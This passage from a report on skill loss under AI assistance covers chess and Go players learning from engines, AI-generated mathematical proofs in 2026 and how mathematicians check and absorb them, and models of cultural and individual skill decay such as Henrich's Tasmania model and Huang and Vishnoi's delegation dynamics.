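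Chess has a more direct test. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people ideas that only a machine had found. The machine was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They first looked for patterns in its neural network that could explain the plans it chose. They then kept only those that contained information absent from human games and helped a second AI choose better moves.

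They then turned the remaining patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The grandmasters solved puzzles alone, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some examples, and then took another test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

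The study tested only four grandmasters. If each player's score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would rise one time in 16. The study compared the players only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than results in real games. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that experts can learn a machine's ideas from well-chosen examples, without an explanation in words.

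Strong players can also go wrong by copying a machine. *Diversifying AI* (2023) recounts a game in which an engine's initial evaluation had the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, had let an engine calculate for longer and realised that his own attack would succeed. Amateurs are more at risk because they can't tell when a recommendation makes sense. Morse finds that weak players are now far too confident that a move is right if KataGo recommends it. He advises people to form their own question before looking at the program's answer. The programmers who learned most from their AI assistant also asked it questions to understand the code.

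### A weakness that another program found

Researchers at MIT, the University of California, Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an early version, which got KataGo to end the game too soon because KataGo wrongly rated its position as already won. The program was poor at Go, and even a middling human player could have countered its moves.

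The researchers later found a more serious weakness. When one group of stones encircled another, KataGo could misjudge whether stones were safe and lose a large group that a decent amateur would have saved. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned to exploit this and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

Professionals had been studying with KataGo for hours a day, apparently without discovering this. They had little reason to look for it, since nobody trying to play good Go would build such a strange position. They had learned a lot from experience about how reliable the program was in ordinary games, but almost nothing about how it behaved outside them.

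But once the other program had found the weakness, people could confirm it by playing it out. So people may be able to check a machine much better than they are if another machine does the searching and the result is easy to verify. KataGo's developers have since trained it on the positions it misjudged, and Morse says the obvious versions of the trick no longer work, though he believes many other weaknesses exist. This one became famous partly because people could easily understand it, so it is weak evidence of how many of the others a person could recognise.

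### Uniform openings and the end of team chess

Choi and colleagues studied the first eight moves that players exchange in a corner of the Go board. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences together made up 8% to 13% of play, but they made up as much as 37% after strong programs became public. The most popular new sequence had hardly ever appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7% of play.

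They also calculated an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the sequences' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20, so by this measure nine-tenths of the variety disappeared.

The new openings were better balanced between the two sides, and players used the saved time for later parts of the game, where preparation helps less. Variety fell partly because players dropped bad ideas. The danger is that everybody now relies on similar programs, and players would find it hard to notice a mistake those programs share. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who reproduce the AI's moves in training instead of developing their own style. But Morse says that professional openings now depend less on long memorised sequences and more on general principles. The two accounts may be compatible,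 since Choi's data end in 2021 and cover only short sequences.

Chess players also tried working with machines. After his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using several computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. For years people cited this as evidence that a person and a machine together would beat either alone. Then engines improved until the person could add almost nothing. In correspondence chess, where the international federation allows engines, most top-level games now end in draws.

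This result is clearer than any from weather forecasting, because anyone can enter an engine alone and see whether a human partner improves its score. People could still play chess well, but their skill no longer helped the team. If employers had been paying for the best possible moves, they would have had little reason to keep paying grandmasters.

### Teachers and motivation

AI has probably weakened the advantage of living near strong teachers. Few people can regularly consult a top professional, even in South Korea, but anyone with a decent computer can consult KataGo. The best players may have gained the most, since they had no stronger players to learn from. The effect on teachers' incomes is less clear. Teachers can still explain a move in terms a beginner understands, which KataGo can't do, and can stop pupils from copying its moves without understanding them.

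Some players lost part of their reason to play. Lee retired three years after his defeat. According to a forum post by smatovic (2026), *Article*, he told a magazine in early 2026 that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Yeon (2026) reported in the Korean *Financial News* that Lee described himself that August as someone who had lost his profession to AI, though he added that there was no need to panic. His complaint is about what the game means rather than how well people play it, since he also believes that Go shows how quickly people improve when they learn from AI.

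Other people have taken up Go since Lee's defeat, including Morse, who enjoys it as an exploration with the other player in which neither needs to know the right answer. Tournament rules can require competitors to play unaided, but they can't supply the motivation to compete, which a professional needs for years before becoming good enough to earn a living.

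## Mathematics when AI finds the proofs

Go players can mostly trust KataGo because the rules define exactly who has won. Mathematicians can check an AI's work even more strictly, since a computer can check each step of a proof, and a proof that passes is right no matter who found it. So when AI takes over the proving, people don't need to worry much about wrong answers, but they could still lose the understanding they need to use a result, see what follows from it and prove the next one.

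### How mathematical knowledge died before AI

Between about 1885 and 1935 a group of Italian geometers, led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi, developed the theory of algebraic surfaces, the shapes that polynomial equations describe. They had excellent intuition for these shapes and found theorems that mathematicians still use. But they relied on that intuition more and more, and by the 1930s outsiders could not tell which published theorems anyone had proved. As late as 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where it pinches like the tip of a double cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed such a surface with 65 nodes.

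Oscar Zariski, a student of Castelnuovo's, tried to set out the school's proofs in a book in 1935 and lost faith in many of them. He and others then rebuilt the subject on modern algebra. Much of what the Italians believed turned out to be true, including their classification of surfaces. The school had masters, apprentices and real insight, but it had stopped correcting its intuition with proof, which gives mathematicians roughly the feedback that a harvest gives farmers.

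William Thurston described a different kind of failure in a 1994 essay on proof and progress in mathematics. In the 1970s he studied foliations, which divide a space into layers, like those of an onion. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. By 1994 he thought few people understood the subject as it had stood at its height, though parts of it were thriving.

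Thurston thought the field still had good questions. He thought people left because his papers assumed insights that few readers shared, and because he had believed his colleagues mainly wanted answers. They wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed theorems of their own to get credit. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought and left others plenty to prove, and that field grew. This is one man's recollection, with no count of who left or why. But if one unusually fast mathematician could drive people out of a field by accident, an AI that works much faster might do so too.

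Mathematicians nearly lost their understanding of how to prove the classification of finite simple groups, because the experts who knew the proof were growing old. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group, in a few infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in articles that run to more than 10,000 pages. One large part was still missing when Daniel Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it only in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

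Few newcomers had learned the methods by then, because the main problem seemed to be solved. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had started to write a single, more orderly proof while people who understood the original were still alive. Gorenstein died in 1992. By 2023, ten volumes had been published and the proof was still unfinished.

A computer check would have caught Severi's false theorem. It would not have brought students back to foliations.

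### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written. In *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counted solutions to 372 major open problems. He thought that if the solutions held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He noted that the model had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

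Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables. A formula contains many clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and the question is whether one can set the variables so that every clause comes out true. Trying all the settings of n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better:

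there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(c × n)

Researchers then used this assumption to show that many other problems were hard too. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

where C is a constant, leaving aside a much smaller factor for the length of the formula. As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any c one might choose, and the hypothesis is false.

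The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to a half only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. This helps explain why Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods programmers already use on such puzzles. The result changes what theorists know about which problems are hard, but it has little effect on how people solve them.

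Anthropic posted its own refutation at almost the same time. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation.

OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". As Scientific American explained, in rare cases the equations imply that a fluid reaches infinite speed, which cannot happen in nature. Many problems are still open, including P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow believes settling it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

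### What a proof in Lean guarantees

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the kernel works properly and nobody has added an extra assumption, the theorem is true as stated. Human referees can't give nearly as much assurance about a long proof.

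Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, which *AI for Mathematics* calls semantic review. One well-known trap is that Lean, when working with whole numbers from zero upwards, defines 3 − 5 as 0 because −2 is not one of those numbers. Somebody who forgets this could "prove" that n − 5 is never negative, and the kernel would accept it. The Lean statement can also differ harmlessly from the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT gives a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof, but only someone who knows the subject can do it.

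A proof can also be correct and correctly stated while nobody knows why it works. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985, when his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of the switching lemma. Fortnow spent many hours on the notation and the probabilities until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. He didn't really understand the lemma until years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

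In 1985 Fortnow had done by hand what the kernel does. Someone who understands a proof can also say which idea makes it work, or guess what will happen if one of the assumptions changes. A machine's proof can pass every test without any such insight. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argued that people usually gain it while they struggle with a proof, and that some of it reaches readers through small choices, such as a new notation or the order of the steps.

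Mathematicians have long used theorems they don't understand. Fortnow says he gave up on fully following several famous proofs in his own field and trusts the authors and other readers. But he could assume that the authors understood those proofs. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, by contrast, appeared on Hexagon, a new repository for mathematics, with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

### How quickly people made sense of the proofs

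Within days of the 3-SAT announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof that gave up the best possible bound for simplicity. Fortnow recommends that people start with O'Donnell's. Bernardo Subercaseaux also noticed a consequence for the old question of how fast an ordinary computer can imitate an idealised one that always guesses right. These researchers reworked the argument and got something new from it. In Burja's terms, this is strong evidence of a living tradition, since people who had only the outward forms could only have repeated OpenAI's paper.

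This evidence concerns one famous result, though, and people who mostly learned their trade before AI could do it for them. The same experts also had hundreds of other manuscripts to read. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post (2026) that more kept arriving while he and his colleagues were still struggling to absorb the earlier ones.

Henry Yuen has worked on a problem about two players who can't talk to each other and have to answer a referee's questions. If they can't always win one round, how quickly does their chance of winning every round fall when they play many at once? In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance does shrink for players who share entangled quantum particles, but his theorem didn't rule out a slow decline. OpenAI's model then proved that the chance falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen is gratified that the proof starts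 where his paper left off. He presumes it is right, partly because of the Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

Other mathematicians have begun to organise this work. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the unique games conjecture, gave a talk on OpenAI's proof of it. Aaronson (2026) posted the talk in *Podcast about the Topic* less than four weeks after the manuscripts came out. In November a group of mathematicians opened MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. They hope conversation will help people see where each field stands and decide what to explore next.

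Famous results will probably get attention first. An obscure theorem might get none for years, and a student looking for a topic may avoid its field in the meantime, as students once avoided foliations.

### Whether solving problems still builds understanding

In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to how AI companies use the solutions. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies treat solutions as a benchmark, so they can produce one and leave the rest of this work undone. The medallists warn that such ideas "would never become fully alive" unless mathematicians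 are willing to take them up.

They also worry about students, whose advisers often choose problems in order to develop their skills. Timothy Gowers, a medallist who did not sign, gives a good example of how this works in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He began with cubes, and looked at the differences between neighbouring ones, then at the differences between those:

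| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 |
| Differences | 1, 7, 19, 37 |
| Differences again | 6, 12, 18 |
| And again | 6, 6 |

He discovered that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you always end up with the same number repeated, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This didn't help him with Fermat, but when he later met difference sequences in class, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. A student with an AI could have had the answer, a proof and an explanation in a minute, and might have skipped the hours of playing with numbers.

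Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, has the same fear, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (Jeong, 2026). Kwon said that students need to get stuck on exercises and work their way out, and that AI is very tempting at exactly that stage. This is an opinion, but it fits the experiments in which programmers and pupils who got answers from AI learned less.

Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but he declined to sign because he doesn't accept that understanding is the real goal and problem-solving only a means to it. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, lean more towards wanting the solution and seek understanding to help them find it. The medallists' account of what motivates people does seem too narrow. But problem-solvers may have the most to lose, since an AI that provides the solution removes their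 reason for trying to understand.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, welcomes the results. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that nobody understands all the mathematics they use, and cites the classification of finite simple groups as a proof too large for one person to absorb. In his view, building on a theorem that a machine has proved and checked would be no different. If the truths are useful, he thinks we should be glad to have them, just as we're glad to have satellite navigation and don't miss the struggle to determine longitude.

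Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding it. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a solution may not care why. But the classification of finite simple groups is an awkward example for him, because experts were so worried about losing the proof that they spent decades rewriting it. The comparison with navigation is also imperfect, because a sailor doesn't have to improve a satellite receiver, while research mathematicians are supposed to extend existing mathematics. Nguyen could answer that AI will do that too. People might then have no practical need for the skill, and would keep it for the same reasons they still play chess.

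In the same pair of responses, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. He argues that departments have counted papers for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for being good at producing them. Thurston made a related complaint in 1994 about a system driven by credit for theorems. If Doğan is right, universities could do a lot about the problem even if AI companies change nothing.

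AI has also exposed mistaken beliefs that experts shared. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture, which solved an eighty-year-old problem of Paul Erdős's. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture. Professional Go players had likewise shared mistaken beliefs about openings until a program corrected them. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician who studied the proof, wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving it.

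Some mathematicians think proving was never the hardest part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem of his that was easy to prove and even to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis expects computer-checked mathematics to split into two libraries, one that people can follow and one whose results are certainly correct but whose proofs no human has ever understood. The second would be an unusual form of dead knowledge, because there would have been no human understanding to lose.

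### Testing authors for understanding

Mathematicians have traditionally expected anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument and to have checked it themselves. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, starts from this norm. Until recently hardly anyone had to enforce the norm, because it was difficult to prove a good theorem without understanding the proof.

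STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started to test whether authors understand their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee for 2027 worries that authors who can't answer basic questions about their work will turn up to give talks. It limits each author to five submissions and publishes the submissions with their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

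Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and be visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Submissions rose despite the limit of five. The two previous conferences each drew about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. The total might have been higher without the limit, and it doesn't indicate how many authors understand their papers.

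The video is a fairly weak test. An author could rehearse a script that an AI had written, and nobody can interrupt a recording as Sipser interrupted Fortnow. A group of theory faculty has proposed a stricter test for hiring, which Fortnow recommends in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of older ones, and would examine the candidate's understanding of them much more thoroughly than before, for example through a talk at the blackboard. Unlike candidates in most oral examinations, a mathematician who disagrees with the examiners can prove the answer on the spot.

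Fortnow is less hopeful about the alternatives. Candidates will word their statements about AI use carefully once committees start to judge those statements, and AI seems to write many recommendation letters. He suggests an AI interviewer could test candidates' understanding, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it.

Some mathematicians choose to keep in practice. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, said in a statement quoted by The Next Web that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. A doctoral student who needs results before the funding runs out may find it harder to work this way.

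Nobody seems to have measured yet whether mathematicians are losing their skill. The warnings come from people who know the field well, but they are predictions, and AI has been this good at research mathematics for only a few months. Universities could start to find out by using the closed-book exams that many doctoral students take early in their training. A department that has kept its students' old answers could reuse some questions from 2016, mix the new answers with the old ones, and have examiners mark them without knowing the year. The department would have to allow for changes in the course and in who applies. Even then, the results would show only whether students can still solve standard problems unaided, and it could take another decade to learn whether they can find new problems.

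## Mathematical models of how skill is lost

Nobody has yet followed a profession through decades of work with AI. Mathematical models require people to state their assumptions and show what would follow from them in the long run, though they can't replace the missing measurements. One model, from archaeology, describes how a skill can fade as each generation copies the one before, and another, from 2026, describes how one person's skill changes as they hand work to an AI.

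### Copying the best person badly

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled a group in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most learners end up less skilled than the person they copy. But they make different mistakes, so a few end up better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

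Henrich used N for the number of learners, α for how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β for how widely the copies vary. The copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards higher skill. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the new generation's average is α − 0.577β below the person they copied. That person, as the best of N people, was on average β × ln N above the old generation's average (ln is the natural logarithm). Putting the two together gives

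change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors lower the average skill, while the chance of finding somebody exceptional raises it, especially in a large group. Variation in the mistakes helps, because if everyone made the same mistake, β would be zero and the skill could only decline.

Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners:

critical N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

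For a skill with α/β = 8, this is e^7.423, or about 1,670. An easier skill with α/β = 6 needs only about 227.

| Learners | Change per generation, α/β = 8 | Change per generation, α/β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,340 | +0.7β | +2.7β |
| 1,670 | 0 | +2.0β |
| 835 | −0.7β | +1.3β |

Halving the number of learners always subtracts about 0.69β, because ln 2 is about 0.69. In a group of 3,340, the first halving stops the harder skill from improving and the second makes it decline, while the easier skill keeps improving.

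Worse copying can do as much harm as a large loss of learners. If α rises by one β, the effect is the same as losing 63% of the learners. If the 19% employment gap among young workers in occupations exposed to AI meant 19% fewer learners, that would subtract only about 0.2β per generation. The rise in α could do far more harm if juniors also see less of how their seniors work because an AI stands between them. A tiny profession has less room for either loss. A pool of fifty to seventy people, the number of good weapons designers insiders counted in the late 1980s, could sustain only skills with α/β below about 4.5 to 4.8.

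Henrich also assumes that everybody can tell who is best. If learners instead pick one person at random, the size of the group doesn't help them, and the formula applies with N = 1. The skill with α/β = 8 then loses about 7.4β per generation on average. This is one way to describe the Royal Navy's trouble with lime juice, since nobody could tell whose remedy was worth copying.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut them off. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. The people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

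The Tasmanians stopped making some things that their ancestors had made. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Some of them were probably used to make warm clothing, which the Tasmanians also lacked by the time Europeans came. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and later Tasmanians were disgusted when Europeans offered them fish. Tasmanian stone tools, meanwhile, became somewhat finer.

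The table shows this pattern, with a smaller group losing hard skills while it keeps improving easy ones. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, left out children, older people and whichever sex did not do the task, and arrived at about 800 learners for a given skill. With α/β = 8, a group of that size would lose about 0.7β of skill per generation. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, call such losses the Tasmanian effect and add that small isolated societies also invent less.

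Other researchers doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything they needed. Some archaeologists have suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protected people from the weather better than clothing, or that seals made fishing unnecessary. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate. Another suggestion is that they had never fished and the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after the fish bones stop.

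Henrich tested the climate argument by looking at Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold as Tasmania. Its people also hunted seals and greased their skin, but they had bows, nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes as well. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they exchanged ideas with larger groups to the north. The comparison is good evidence that climate alone doesn't explain the loss, though the two places differed in many ways.

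In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object to the model itself. In simulations, population size made no difference to skill if people copied the most common behaviour or learned only from a parent. If people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. The paper cites several field studies in which children in small societies learned mainly from their parents.

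Henrich had anticipated this and let learners copy their parents some of the time. The skill then changed more slowly, but the critical number stayed the same. However, his formula for this case gives no loss when everyone learns only from their parents. He seems to have assumed that children match their parents on average, which is optimistic for skills that are supposed to be hard to copy.

Vaesen and colleagues also note that people can respond to a loss. A group without its best net-makers could spend more time practising, or carry on with worse nets and catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich's explanation requires the group to switch to something simpler instead. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that the archaeological record from Tasmania conflicts with Henrich's model, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016).

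The general mechanism is plausible, at least where learners can recognise and reach the best practitioners. But Henrich designed the model to explain Tasmania, so the Tasmanian case can't confirm it. He also had no measurements of α or β for any of the tools, so a figure like 1,670 illustrates the formula and is not an estimate of how many practitioners a profession needs to keep its skill.

### One person and an AI

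*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single person rather than generations of people. The person faces many similar tasks, doing some alone and handing others to an AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The person's unaided skill, from 0 to 1 (the best possible) |
| a | The AI's skill on the same scale |
| p | Delegation, the share of tasks the person hands to the AI |
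| Δ | How strongly delegation erodes skill, compared with how strongly practice builds it |
| κ | How quickly the person changes p |

The expected error is (1 − θ)² when the person does a task and (1 − a)² when the AI does it. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

In the equation for skill, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is largest when people do most of the work themselves and still have much to learn. The term Δpθ is the loss from disuse, which grows with delegation and with how much skill people have. In the equation for delegation, the bracket compares the two errors, so people delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

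Suppose first that p never changes, perhaps because an employer has fixed it. Skill stops changing when learning equals loss, so (1 − p)(1 − θ) = Δpθ, which gives

final skill = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, the results are:

| Share delegated (p) | Calculation | Final skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 ÷ 1.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 ÷ 1.9 | 0.05 |

A person's final skill doesn't depend on their initial skill. An expert and a beginner who each delegate half their work both end up at 0.33, the expert by forgetting and the beginner by learning. If a person delegates all their work (p = 1), their final skill is zero, which fits the Finnish accountants, whose software had done the whole of one task.

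Huang and Vishnoi chose Δ = 2 for illustration, and the model's results depend heavily on that value. A practice floor that required people to do at least a fifth of their work unaided would keep p at or below 0.8. Someone who delegated up to that limit would keep a skill of 0.11 if Δ were 2, but 0.71 if Δ were 0.1. A regulator would therefore have to measure Δ for a profession before setting such a rule.

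### Why two people can end up at opposite extremes

When people adjust p according to results, the outcome depends on where they start. For example, suppose Anna and Ben both have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. The other values, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, come from Huang and Vishnoi's standard illustration.

Anna begins by delegating 20% of her tasks. The AI is better than she is, so she gradually delegates more, up to about 25%. But she is still practising enough to improve, and she overtakes the AI. Delegating then makes her results worse, so she cuts back, practises more and approaches full skill.

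Ben begins at 30%. His skill rises to about 0.43, but by then he is delegating about 40% of his work, which is too much for him to keep improving. As his skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so he delegates still more, until he has no skill left and delegates all his work.

These are the only two stable outcomes. Between them lies a balance point where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates just enough for learning to equal loss:

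θ = a and p = (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + Δa)

Here the balance point is a skill of 0.5 and a share of one third. It is unstable, so almost any disturbance sends the person towards either full skill or none. A boundary through this point separates the starting positions that lead to each outcome. It slopes upwards, so more skilled people can delegate more at the start and still reach full skill. But even an excellent practitioner can end up with no skill if they start by delegating nearly all their work.

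A better AI lowers the boundary. If the AI's skill is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the balance point is at a share of 18%. For somebody with a skill of 0.4, the boundary is then at most 18%, because it never falls as skill rises. Anna, who starts at 20%, is now above it and ends up like Ben. She would need longer to overtake the better AI, and in the meantime she keeps delegating more because it gets better results than she does.

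Those results are accurate, which makes the trap hard to see. Someone who starts out worse than the AI can do better with it at first than alone. But Huang and Vishnoi prove that by the time practice alone would have made this person as good as the AI, they must have started doing worse than if they had never had it. The disadvantage then shrinks to nothing for people on Anna's original path, but it is permanent for people like Ben.

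Beginners are in the most danger in the model. With the standard values, somebody with a skill of 0.1 who starts by delegating 5% of their work loses all their skill. This is hard to reconcile with the customer-support agents and trainee endoscopists who learned well with AI. One reason for the mismatch is that in the main version of the model, people learn nothing from the AI's work.

In another version they do learn from it, with a strength that can be called c. Somebody who delegates everything then keeps a skill of

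c × a ÷ (c + Δ)

With Δ = 2 and an AI at 0.9, this is 0.45 if c = 2 and 0.81 if c = 18. The support agents may have had a high c, while a programmer who pastes in code without reading it has a c near zero. In this version, learning from the AI also lowers the skill of anyone who is already better than it. Go players can learn from both their own play and the AI, because tournament rules hold p at zero during serious games and they can study KataGo's moves afterwards.

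### What the result depends on

In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, practice eventually brings everybody to full skill. A person who keeps working alone therefore overtakes any imperfect AI, so dependence is always a mistake. This would not be true in Go, where no amount of practice makes a professional as good as KataGo. A professional who could delegate every move would get better results than before, despite losing their skill. But they would lose the ability to play without KataGo or to notice its mistakes, and the model leaves out the value of both.

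The model also treats skill as a single number. Huang and Vishnoi tried a version with two skills and still found two extremes, but both skills had the same rate of delegation. Airline pilots, who practise hand-flying more than navigating without the computer, can keep the first skill while losing the second.

The model's most important assumption for the professions in this report is that an outside judge, such as a teacher, marks every piece of work. Huang and Vishnoi allow the comparison with the AI to be noisy or biased, but they don't consider what happens when there are no marks, so what follows goes beyond their paper.

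Suppose only a fraction f of unaided work brings feedback, and people learn only from that part. The learning term becomes f(1 − p)(1 − θ), and with fixed delegation skill settles at

f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + Δp]

With Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, somebody who always gets feedback ends up at a skill level of 0.54, as before, and somebody who gets feedback on one task in ten ends up at 0.10. With no feedback, any fixed amount of delegation eventually reduces skill to zero. Somebody who delegates nothing and gets no feedback stays at the same skill level, which roughly describes the psychotherapists whose results hardly changed with experience.

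The equation for delegation also fails without feedback. Anna was safe because she could see that she had started to do better than the AI. If she couldn't compare the results, she would have to go by the AI's reputation, its convenience or her employer's instructions. She might then hand over work that she did better herself. People in a profession that distrusted AI might also refuse a tool that would have helped them. We would no longer have reason to expect exactly two stable outcomes, because how much people relied on AI wouldn't depend on how good they were.

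This roughly explains why some fields are more exposed than others. Programmers can delegate whole tasks and often find out quickly whether the result runs, so their situation is closest to Anna and Ben's. Doctors who never hear about a missed diagnosis are closer to the version without feedback, where even moderate delegation could do significant harm.

### Models fitted to data

Others have tried to attach such equations to measurements. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a model much like Huang and Vishnoi's, with social pressure to adopt AI added. For each of four fields they took one reported decline and calculated

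forgetting rate = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

In the Polish colonoscopy study, the decline was 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a rate of 0.020 per week. A 50% decline would have given a rate of 0.058 and an equally exact fit, because an equation with one adjustable number can match any single decline. The fit is therefore no reason to prefer this equation to a straight line. Park and colleagues concede that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". They see some value in the same equations working for all four fields, but the equations would have worked for any four declines.

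Some of the declines don't measure forgetting. The 17% decline for Turkish pupils who had used a chatbot measures what they failed to learn. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues turned a correlation between use and memory into a 30% loss. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly everyone would once have passed.

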